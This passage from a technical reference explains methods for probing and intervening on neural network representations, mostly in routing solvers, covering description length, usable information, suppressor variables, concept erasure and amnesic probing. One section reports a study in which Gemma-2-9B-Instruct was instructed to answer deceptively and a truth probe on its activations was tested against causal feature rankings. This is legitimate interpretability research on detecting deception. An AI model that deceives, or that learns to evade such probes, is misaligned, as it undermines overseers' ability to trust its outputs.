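Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as the length of a message. Two people both have the embeddings, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all labels have arrived. The total length is

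$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1}, \dots, y_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1}, \dots, h_{t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels, and $S$ is the number of blocks. A label takes fewer bits to send when the probe predicts it well. If the probe becomes accurate only after thousands of examples, many of the earlier labels take more bits to send, so $L$ reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how quickly the probe reached it.

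Description length can distinguish cases that probe accuracy does not. Voita and Titov found that accuracy did not substantially favour pretrained language models over randomly initialised ones, and that it could be similar for real linguistic labels and random ones. Description length distinguished both pairs and was more stable. Barez and colleagues summarise the method as a shift from asking whether a property can be extracted to asking how easily it can be extracted.

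For distance, a researcher could sort the values into $K$ bins. The number of examples would matter even with a linear probe, because a least-squares probe with $p$ inputs predicts new pairs better than the plain mean only after training on about $p/R^2$ pairs, where $R^2$ is the score it would eventually reach. This is about 1,000 pairs for the Attention Model's last layer on 20-node instances without products, and about 256 for LEHD's first decoder layer (this reference's own calculation). The Attention Model's message would be longer both because its probe ends up less accurate and because the probe needs about four times as many pairs to beat the mean.

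### Usable information and conditional probing

Another approach keeps the language of information but fixes the kind of probe in advance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define the information that a family $V$ of predictors can use as

$$I_V(H \to D) = H_V(D) - H_V(D \mid H)$$

where $H_V(D \mid H)$ is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in the family achieves with the embeddings as input, and $H_V(D)$ is the lowest it achieves without any input. If $V$ contained every possible predictor, this would be ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and a layer can increase the usable information by rearranging what the input already contained.

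For a linear probe there is a simple conversion. Suppose the predictors in $V$ output a normal distribution, with the probe's prediction as its mean and the same spread for every pair. Then

$$I_V = -\tfrac12 \log_2 (1 - R^2)$$

so each bit corresponds to halving the typical error. Applied to Zhang and colleagues' scores for 20-node instances, the formula gives the following values.

| Usable information about distance, in bits (this reference's own calculation) | Without products | With products |
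|---|---|---|
| Initial embeddings of the Attention Model | 0 | 0.90 |
| Attention Model, last layer | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| POMO, last layer | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| LEHD, last decoder layer | 2.05 | 2.05 |

When the probe uses products, POMO's six layers add only about a quarter of a bit to what the same probe gets from the initial embeddings, while the Attention Model's three layers add a full bit. The R² scores of 0.79 and 0.93 understate this difference.

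Subtracting two scores is still a rough comparison, because an embedding could replace some information from the input while adding something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Probing*, give the predictor the baseline $B$ in both cases and measure what the embeddings add to it:

$$I_V(H \to D \mid B) = H_V(D \mid B) - H_V(D \mid B, H)$$

They used context-free word vectors as the baseline and found that parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers of a language model than earlier probing had suggested. The second term can't be larger than the loss from the embeddings alone, so the differences in the table are lower bounds for the conditional value, apart from fitting errors. The Attention Model's embeddings give a linear probe with products at least one bit of information beyond the baseline.

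Information that is new to that probe can still be easy to compute, though. If the probe family can also use the squares of the coordinates, the coordinates alone provide about 2.0 bits, slightly more than the Attention Model's last layer in the table, and the lower bound disappears (this reference's own calculation). Any statement about usable information therefore has to specify the probe family.

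The road-network study by Narad and his co-authors comes close to conditional probing, because it scored raw inputs alone and then raw inputs together with embeddings. This comparison shows what the network as a whole adds. Measuring how much of that came from training requires using the same network, untrained, as the baseline.

### Encoders with random weights

An untrained encoder already combines each node's coordinates with information about the other nodes. Random queries and keys tend to produce compatibilities of similar size, so the softmax gives every node roughly the same weight, and each node receives roughly the average of all the values. Each node's embedding then contains information about the centre of the instance as well as the node's own position. Small differences between the attention weights shift this average depending on the node's position.

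The feed-forward part makes the result nonlinear. Roughly speaking, each hidden unit's output is zero on one side of a line and rises steadily on the other, like a sheet of paper folded once. The network adds together hundreds of these folds, at random angles and with random weights, to produce 128 curved functions of the node's position. A probe can combine these functions to approximate others, including the squared distance from the centre of the square.

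An untrained layer could thus bring a probe without products close to the ceiling of 0.23, and a probe with products to 0.94 or more (this reference's own argument). The Attention Model's scores are about that high, so attributing them to training requires a comparison with an untrained encoder.

*Probing Neural TSP Representations for Prescriptive Decision Support* (February 2026 version) repeats its probes for the two what-if tasks on an encoder with the same architecture but random weights, using the same probe settings.

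| Top-1 accuracy | Node removal, linear probe | Node removal, transformer probe | Edge forbidding, linear probe | Edge forbidding, transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 15.8% | 50.3% | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained encoder | 41.3% | 61.5% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Difference, in points | 25.5 | 11.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 |

Training helped in all four cases, but how much it helped depended on the probe. This was clearest for node removal, where training added 25.5 points with the linear probe but only 11.2 with the transformer probe. The transformer probe can compare all the nodes itself, so it can work out from barely processed positions much of what the linear probe must get from the trained encoder.

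The difference of 11.2 points is also the least certain of the four. With 250 test instances, it is about two and a half standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent (this reference's own calculation). The test set for edges was smaller, but the differences are much larger.

The group also compared the linear probe's ranking of all 100 nodes with the true ranking. On the untrained encoder the correlation was 0.002, so the probe had learned nothing about the nodes' order apart from sometimes finding the best stop. On the trained encoder the correlation was 0.405. When the group compared layers at several points during training, probes did better on the final layer than on earlier ones. This gap widened as training went on, which the architecture alone would not explain.

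On node removal, the transformer trained on raw geometry did better than the transformer probe on the untrained encoder, probably because its input included each node's distance to its nearest neighbour. For edges, the probe on the untrained encoder did better, perhaps because random attention passes on some information about the rest of the instance. With so few test instances, the difference for edges could also be chance.

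The comparison is limited because the paper describes only one random encoder, and another draw of weights might score somewhat differently. The probe settings were also chosen on trained embeddings, which may put the untrained ones at a disadvantage. Such settings can affect accuracy considerably. For example, in a separate test with a single seed, changing only the linear probe's training objective raised its accuracy on node removal from 30.7 to 41.7 per cent. Training the solver changed the transformer probe's accuracy by about as much.

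Random networks can also do well under methods other than probing. Barez and colleagues report an example from Sutter and colleagues (2025) involving causal abstraction, a method that matches a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. If the matching function is complex enough, it can map even a randomly initialised network onto the algorithm. Barez and colleagues suspect that small test sets contribute to these spurious matches. They advise researchers to prefer simple probes and compare them with probes on random representations.

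That comparison with a random encoder is missing for distance in routing solvers. Zhang and colleagues use the embeddings before attention as a baseline, but these can't replace it because they haven't gone through the averaging or the folding. The test would be easy to run because the solvers' code is public, and a researcher could repeat it with ten or twenty random encoders to see how much the scores vary.

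Training has most likely contributed to LEHD's scores, though an untrained version might do better than expected. LEHD's decoder marks the current node, so even with random weights each candidate would receive a trace of that node's position that a linear probe could separate from the traces of other nodes. The feed-forward part could then combine this position with the candidate's own, and the score without products might well exceed 0.23. But with nearly equal attention weights in a 20-node instance, the current node would supply only about a twentieth of what each candidate receives. It seems unlikely that a feed-forward part with random weights could turn so weak a signal into distances with a typical error of 0.006, as the trained decoder's first layer does (this reference's own argument).

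## Why a decodable property may go unused

Suppose a distance probe passes every check. It beats the same probe on raw coordinates and on untrained encoders, fails on a control task, and keeps its score on new instances. These results would show that training made distance easier to extract from the embeddings, but the solver may still choose its next stop without using distance in that form.

Belinkov (2021) gives the standard statement of this problem in *Probing Classifiers*. He points out that the network and the probe are trained separately. The network only supplies embeddings for the probe, and its original task plays no further part in the experiment. He adds that early probing work largely assumed that the network uses what the probe finds.

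### By-products, stand-ins and ignored directions

A property can be a by-product of another computation. In LEHD's decoder, each candidate attends to the current node and to all the other remaining nodes. Training might make candidates attend mostly to nearby nodes because the solver uses how crowded each candidate's surroundings are. A candidate near the current node would then take in more of the current node's vector than a distant one would. A probe could use that amount to recover distance, even though the solver uses only the crowding (this reference's own argument).

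The embedding may also contain something that merely correlates with distance, such as a candidate's rank among the current node's neighbours. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) warn in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can show only that some correlate of the chosen property is present, not which correlate it is or how many there are.

Finally, later layers may ignore the direction along which the property varies. LEHD's last step is the clearest case, because it turns each candidate's embedding into a score with a single weighted sum:

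$$u_j = w^{\top} h_j, \qquad w^{\top}(h_j + v) = w^{\top} h_j \quad \text{whenever } w^{\top} v = 0$$

Adding a vector $v$ perpendicular to $w$ changes the embedding but not the score. In a space of 128 dimensions, 127 independent directions are perpendicular to $w$, and a probe can use all of them (this reference's own calculation). A probe with an R² of 0.94 on that layer could therefore depend entirely on parts of the embedding that have no effect on the route. These parts can easily survive to the last layer, because each attention layer adds its result to the old embedding and training doesn't penalise harmless leftovers.

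### Training on tasks that make a property useless

Ravichander and her co-authors tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs in the MultiNLI dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it cannot help a network distinguish the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject is singular (102,452 pairs) and every object is singular (43,178 pairs).

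They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on each restricted set, and the same encoders on equally large random samples of the full data. They froze the encoders and trained a probe with 200 hidden units to recover the property from new sentences in which it varied. The words that indicate the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising words could not explain its accuracy. The table gives results for the encoder that averages its hidden vectors over the sentence, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

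| Probe accuracy | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property varied in training | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Property constant in training | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Varied, word vectors trained from scratch | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Constant, word vectors trained from scratch | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

With pretrained word vectors, making the property useless for the task never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points for any of the four encoders, and accuracy rose slightly in two of the twelve comparisons. Much of the accuracy came from the word vectors, which earlier researchers had trained on other text and which already contained a good deal of grammar. Without them (lower half of the table), accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points but stayed above chance, and it again made almost no difference whether the property was useful for the task.

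The networks trained on the full data may well have used tense. But the networks with no reason to use it gave nearly the same probe scores, so we can't tell from the scores whether a network used tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also ran a more tightly controlled test with an artificial task. Each example had two strings of the letters a and b, and the correct answer depended only on whether both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random, somewhere after the first letter. A probe still detected which strings contained a c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. When they reduced the encoder from 600 hidden units to as few as 10, task accuracy stayed about the same while the probe's accuracy fell. Encoders seem more likely to retain irrelevant information when they have spare capacity, and a routing solver that uses 128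 numbers to represent a node with two coordinates has plenty.

This reference proposes a routing version of the experiment that would be simple to run. A researcher could train a CVRP solver on instances in which one vehicle can carry the whole load, while still supplying each customer's demand as an input. Demand would then not affect the shortest route. A probe on the first layer would still recover demand perfectly, and a probe on the last layer would show how much of this irrelevant information remains after training.

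### Large weights on entries without signal

A researcher might hope to learn more from the probe's weights than from its score, by checking which entries of the embedding the probe depends on. This has been a common step in language research. Barez and colleagues recount how Dalvi and others used probe weights in 2019 to pick out individual neurons that had learned a concept. The arithmetic of least squares gives a reason for caution. With all quantities measured from their means, the weights that minimise the squared error are

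$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(h, y)$$

The first factor is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the entries of $h$, which adjusts each weight for how the entries vary together. The second contains the covariance of each entry with the property $y$. An entry unrelated to $y$ can get a large weight if it helps cancel noise in another entry.

Consider an embedding with two entries in a CVRP solver. Let $y$ be the distance to the current node and $r$ the customer's demand, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Researchers draw demands independently of positions, so the two are uncorrelated. Suppose training has produced

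$$h_1 = y + 2r, \qquad h_2 = r$$

The second entry contains demand and nothing else. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $\mathrm{cov}(h, y) = (1, 0)$, which gives $w = (1, -2)$. The probe predicts distance as $h_1 - 2h_2$ and is always right. For a customer with distance 1 and demand 0.5, the entries are 2 and 0.5, and the prediction is 2 − 1 = 1.

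| This reference's own calculation | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | distance and demand | demand |
| Covariance with distance | 1 | 0 |
| Probe weight | 1 | −2 |
| R² of a probe on this entry alone | 0.2 | 0 |

The probe gives the larger weight to the entry with no signal about distance. Deleting that entry from the probe's inputs would lower R² from 1 to 0.2, which looks like strong evidence that the entry stores distance.

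Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) analyzed this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives them weights of equal size. In another example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the channels have correlated noise. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

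Statisticians call an entry like this a suppressor variable. It also misleads more elaborate methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested popular methods for explaining a model's predictions, using artificial images with known suppressors. Most could not tell the suppressors from the pixels that differed between the classes.

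Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into a pattern, which shows how strongly the decoded quantity appears in each channel. For a single decoded quantity the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^{\top} h)}$$

In the two-entry example this gives (1, 0), which correctly assigns distance to the first entry only. The pattern is also the direction in which the embedding moves when distance grows and demand stays the same. A step along the probe's weights, sized to raise the probe's output by 1, instead changes the entries by 0.2 and −0.4, which amounts to raising distance by 1 and lowering demand by 0.4 (this reference's own calculation). If a researcher made that change in a solver and the route changed, they could not tell whether distance or demand had caused it.

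The pattern describes the embeddings, so it doesn't establish that the solver uses a property either. In the example, the rest of the solver might read demand from the second entry and ignore the first, and the pattern for distance would still be (1, 0).

For some layers, the probe's weights are not unique. The initial embedding of a CVRP customer has 128 entries computed from three numbers, so these embeddings do not vary in 125 independent directions. The matrix $\Sigma$ therefore has no inverse for these embeddings, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same predictions (this reference's own calculation). The set a researcher sees depends on the software that fits the probe.

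### Regression probes with inert directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied what this instability does to attempts at intervention. They split the activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The weight of a regression probe on one such direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

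where $f$ is the property, $\sigma_v^2$ the variance along the direction, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero, and ridge regression uses a positive value.

Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations barely vary can get a very large weight. For example, a direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 gets only 0.5. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.45 (this reference's own calculation).

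Emneby and his co-authors tried both kinds of probe on two networks. One was a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it must track the probability of each state, and the correct output for any set of probabilities is known exactly. The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, completing sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19". For Llama, the property was the person's birth year, and the intervention replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's. If the network uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the other person's birth decade.

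The reference method was Distributed Alignment Search, which learns a direction by trying interventions and keeping what changes the output correctly. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

| | Probe error | Error after intervention | Angle to the reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 90° |
| Small transformer, best ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 29° |
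| Small transformer, reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Llama-2-7B, best ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Llama-2-7B, reference | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

Emneby and colleagues found that the least-squares probes decoded best, but intervening along their directions had practically no effect. For Llama-2-7B, the error without any intervention was 13.7, a typical miss of 3.7 decades. The best ridge probe reduced the miss to about 2.7 decades (this reference's own calculation). In the small transformer, more than 90 per cent of the least-squares probe's squared weight fell on a single direction with almost no variance.

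Testing on new data would have exposed the problem in only one of the two networks. In Llama, the least-squares probe had 4,096 inputs and 8,000 examples. Its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. In the small transformer, the least-squares probe still decoded ten times better than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, even though it was inert.

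Interventions along other directions moved the output as predicted, so both networks do use the property. A researcher who had intervened only along the least-squares probe's weights would have made the opposite mistake of concluding that Llama-2-7B does not use birth year here.

Emneby and his co-authors recommend fitting the probe with a penalty, chosen by how well interventions work rather than by how well the probe decodes. There is less evidence for that advice than there is against plain least squares. It comes from two networks, the theory covers only regression, and even the best ridge probe removed only half of the error in Llama-2-7B. Distance probes on routing solvers have 256 inputs and around 8,000 pairs, so sampling noise should distort their weights less, but the problem occurred in the small transformer without any sampling noise.

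### Features that move the probe and features that move the output

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements, with an AUC of 0.98, using the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively, replying "True" or "False" to each statement. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at one layer into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in them.

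The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, and their rank correlation over all features was 0.10. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
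| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. The alignment ranking doesn't account for how active a feature is. A feature can align with the probe's weights but rarely be active, so removing it changes little.

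The paper's title overstates its results. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1 per cent of answers flipped, so the direction does affect the output. They found the most effective set of 16 features by combining each feature's alignment with the probe's direction and how active the feature was. Ranking features by alignment alone failed, and ranking them by sensitivity alone did no better. In a held-out test, the gap between features high in both rankings and features high only in the probe's ranking narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. These results come from one layer of one model and one autoencoder.

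### Distance or the solver's own preference

A good solver mostly moves to a nearby node, so its score for each candidate correlates strongly with distance, however the solver computes it. In LEHD, that score is a weighted sum of the last layer's entries, so any linear probe on that layer can access it. A distance probe there may therefore partly recover the solver's preference among candidates, even if the solver did not use distance to form that preference.

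A preference score could produce a high R² for distance even if it contained no lengths and only ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. At the start of a tour, the best prediction of distance from a candidate's rank would have an R² of roughly 0.84 with 100 nodes and 0.77 with 20 (this reference's own calculation). LEHD's last layer scores higher, at 0.96 and 0.94, so it must contain more than this ranking. The additional information may still lie in directions that the final weighted sum ignores.

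This explanation is less convincing for LEHD's first decoder layer. The R² there is 0.9994, far higher than an ordering could give, and five more layers follow before the solver computes its scores.

In the Attention Model and POMO, the embeddings are fixed before the route begins, so no single embedding can contain a preference for the next step. But these solvers compute their scores from the product of a query and a key, which a probe with product terms can partly imitate. Training shapes the embeddings so that this product is high for good next stops, which are mostly nearby. This could explain part of the rise from 0.71 on raw coordinates to 0.93 in the Attention Model's last layer.

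Accuracy is even harder to interpret for probes that look for optimal edges. Training pushes the solver to give the optimal next node the highest score, so a probe that finds optimal edges in LEHD's last layer may only be reconstructing what the output layer computes. Its AUC would then rise with depth because later layers are closer to the final scores.

Researchers can check for this without changing anything inside the solver (this reference's own proposal). One way is conditional probing with the solver's score as the baseline, which means fitting one probe on the score alone and another on the score and the embedding together. Another is to test the probe on pairs of candidates that the solver scores equally but that lie at different distances. If the probe cannot order these pairs by distance, its accuracy came from the solver's preference. A probe that can order them shows that distance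 is present separately from the preference, but not whether the solver uses it.

### The case for probing

A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If a flexible probe with plenty of data cannot recover a property from an embedding, a later step that works on that embedding alone cannot be using the property. LEHD's last step works this way because it scores each candidate separately. The inference is weaker in earlier layers, where attention can bring in the missing information from other nodes' embeddings.

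A probe's failure to decode a property is evidence that the layer lacks it only if the probe is flexible enough to find it. The linear probe is not flexible enough for the distance between two candidates, so its low score in LEHD's last layer does not show that this distance is missing there.

Successful probes can help in choosing which properties to test, even if they are poor evidence that a model uses those properties. Belinkov describes mixed results from studies that checked probes by intervention. In one, using a probe for singular and plural to change a language model's activations improved its grammatical agreement. In another, known as amnesic probing, removing a highly decodable property often did little damage. He also cites a study in which the ease of extracting a property, measured by description length, correlated with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

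The two experiments from 2026 also support this view. The ridge probes of Emneby and his co-authors were fitted without data on the effects of interventions, yet the best of them came within 30 degrees of the direction that the intervention method found. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, and only about a dozen candidate probes needed testing. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the two top-100 lists share only 12 features, but the number expected by chance is 0.6.

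To find out whether a routing solver uses distance, an experimenter without probe results would have to test every layer, every pair of nodes and a great many directions. Probing has reduced that work for LEHD by showing that a candidate's distance to the current node is easiest to decode after the first decoder layer. An experimenter would therefore start at that layer, by changing how far one candidate appears to be from the current node.

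## Testing use by changing the representation

A researcher can test whether a network uses a property by changing that property inside the network and comparing the outputs. Let $h$ be an embedding at some layer and $g$ everything the network computes after that layer. A normal run outputs $g(h)$. In a second run, the researcher replaces $h$ with an altered embedding $h'$, and the remaining layers output $g(h')$. The weights and the input are the same in both runs, so any difference in the output comes from the alteration.

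A change in the solver's output is evidence that it uses a particular property only if the output changes as we would expect from a solver that uses it. Suppose a route built by LEHD ends at node 3, and the nearest candidates are node 7, at a distance of 0.08, and node 12, at 0.10. The researcher alters node 7's embedding after the first decoder layer so that it encodes a distance of 0.30. If the solver uses distance, the probability that it selects node 7 next should fall. If the altered embedding encodes 0.04 instead, the probability should rise. Random damage to the embedding might also lower the probability, but it would be unlikely to produce both effects. A good solver sometimes skips the nearest node, so the researcher has to average over many instances.

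Interventions either remove a property from the representation or replace its value. If the solver uses the property, removing it should make the output worse, but so would many other kinds of damage. Replacing the value should produce a specific new output, so a positive result is harder to explain by other causes.

### Erasing a property

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), removes a property that comes in categories, such as near and far. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the category from the embedding and then deletes the direction of its weights $w$:

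$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w^{\top} h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

That classifier now gives the same answer for every embedding. A new classifier trained on the projected embeddings can often still do better than chance, because several directions may each capture part of the property. The researcher therefore removes the new classifier's direction too, and repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common category.

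LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this in one step. It removes all covariance between the embedding and the property, and among the linear maps with a constant that achieve this, it changes the embeddings least on average. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the formula is

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{+1/2} (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean embedding and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of its entries. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the embeddings so that their entries are uncorrelated and vary equally, $P$ picks out the direction that covaries with the property, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the rescaling. For a single numerical property the formula simplifies to

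$$h' = h - a\,\hat y$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction of the best least-squares probe, measured from its mean, and $a$ is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend reading in place of the probe's weights (this reference's own derivation). INLP deletes the direction of the probe's weights, while LEACE subtracts the probe's prediction along the direction in which the embedding actually varies with the property.

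The earlier example of a CVRP embedding with entries $y + 2r$ and $r$, where $y$ is distance and $r$ is demand, shows the difference. The best probe for distance has weights (1, −2), and the pattern is (1, 0). The table shows the projection step with the regression weights (1, −2).

| This reference's own calculation | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | R² for distance | R² for demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | y + 2r | r | 1 | 1 |
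| After one projection | 0.8y + 2r | 0.4y + r | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| After two projections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After LEACE | 2r | r | 0 | 1 |

One projection leaves some information about distance in the representation, and a second removes information about demand as well as distance. LEACE removes the distance information and keeps the demand information. The example favors LEACE because distance and demand are uncorrelated in it. If they were correlated, removing one would also remove part of the other.

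Experiments on language embeddings also show that removing information can change the representation more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between two groups' means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the similarities between other words less. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that every projection also shrinks the embedding, which approaches zero after enough steps.

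Linear erasure also leaves nonlinear information intact. The raw coordinates of two random points in the square have no covariance with their distance, so LEACE would return them unchanged, and every distance could still be computed from them (this reference's own argument). The same limit applies to the Attention Model and POMO, because their decoders multiply two embeddings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can still rank one group above the other after erasure, because equal group means don't imply an AUC of 0.5.

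When the researcher knows the true value for every embedding, a more precise edit is possible. The appendix of *LEACE* (2023) derives an oracle version:

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hz}\, \Sigma_{zz}^{+}\, (z - E[z])$$

One way to remove a quantity from an embedding is to subtract the part that a regression on its true value $z$ explains, which avoids relying on a probe's estimate. In a routing instance, the true value of every distance can be computed from the coordinates, whereas in language research someone has to label each word first.

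### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test which grammatical properties a language model needs. They took the last-layer embeddings of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, and removed one property at a time with INLP. They passed the altered embeddings to the output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. Without any removal, it was right about 94 per cent of the time, because the input in this experiment included the word itself.

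| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
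| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe identified the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent from always guessing the more common answer, yet removing that information did not harm the model's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, but removing them harmed performance the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal.

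That finding is tentative because the experiment tested only six properties. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the experiment could easily have missed a strong relationship. The raw drops also depend on both a property's importance and the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738 of BERT's 768. Subtracting the drop from removing random directions leaves only 5 points for grammatical relations and 44 for fine parts of speech, and raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58 (this reference's own calculation). The two phrase properties are stronger evidence than the correlation, because they were easy to decode and removing them caused no drop.

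A second control checks whether the removal took away too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained only the output step. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 12 to 93 per cent, so the missing labels could account for the damage. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 74 per cent, and they conclude that the 738 removed directions also contained unrelated information.

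The null result for phrases applies to one layer and one way of running the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent.

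### Moving an embedding along a direction

To replace a value, the researcher can push the embedding until a probe predicts the desired one. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the smallest change that raises its prediction by $\delta$ is

$$\Delta h = \frac{\delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Emneby and colleagues applied a version of this formula that handles several properties at once to their small transformer. A step along the probe's weights can also change unrelated properties, as in the example with distance and demand. A step of $a\,\delta$ along the pattern also raises the prediction by $\delta$ and is often the better choice (this reference's own derivation). A nonlinear probe has no single direction, so researchers adjust the embedding in small steps that reduce the probe's error for the desired value.

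The best-known spatial example comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. Nonlinear probes recovered the state of each square from the model's activations. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe predicted a different disc on one square, and the model's predicted legal moves changed to fit the edited board.

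The rules of Othello allow an unusually precise prediction of what the edit should do. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. If a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, Black may play on the empty square. If an edit turns the white disc black, that row no longer allows the move, and the move's probability should collapse unless another line allows it. General damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves for edit after edit. Nanda and colleagues (2023) later found that linear probes also work if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than black or white. Adding the matching direction to the activations again changed the predicted moves.

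Research on maps in language models began with decoding. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events, and chose the ridge penalty by how well the probes decoded held-out examples. According to Emneby and colleagues, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) then showed that linear directions for such numerical attributes also affect the output. Emneby and colleagues tested birth years in Llama-2-7B, and they report that Modell (2026) steered a curved representation of time in the same model.

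Unlike a year, a location needs two numbers, so a causal test for maps should also check that the two are represented separately. A researcher could replace the latitude component of Rome's activation with Oslo's, then ask the model whether Rome is farther north than several other cities. The answers should change to match Oslo's latitude, while answers about east and west, or about the language spoken in Rome, should stay the same (this reference's own proposal).

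### Activation patching

Activation patching does not need a probe. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies an internal vector from the source run into the base run. If the base output then moves towards the source output, something in that vector affects the output. The network produced the copied vector itself, but the vector may be inconsistent with the other activations in the base run.

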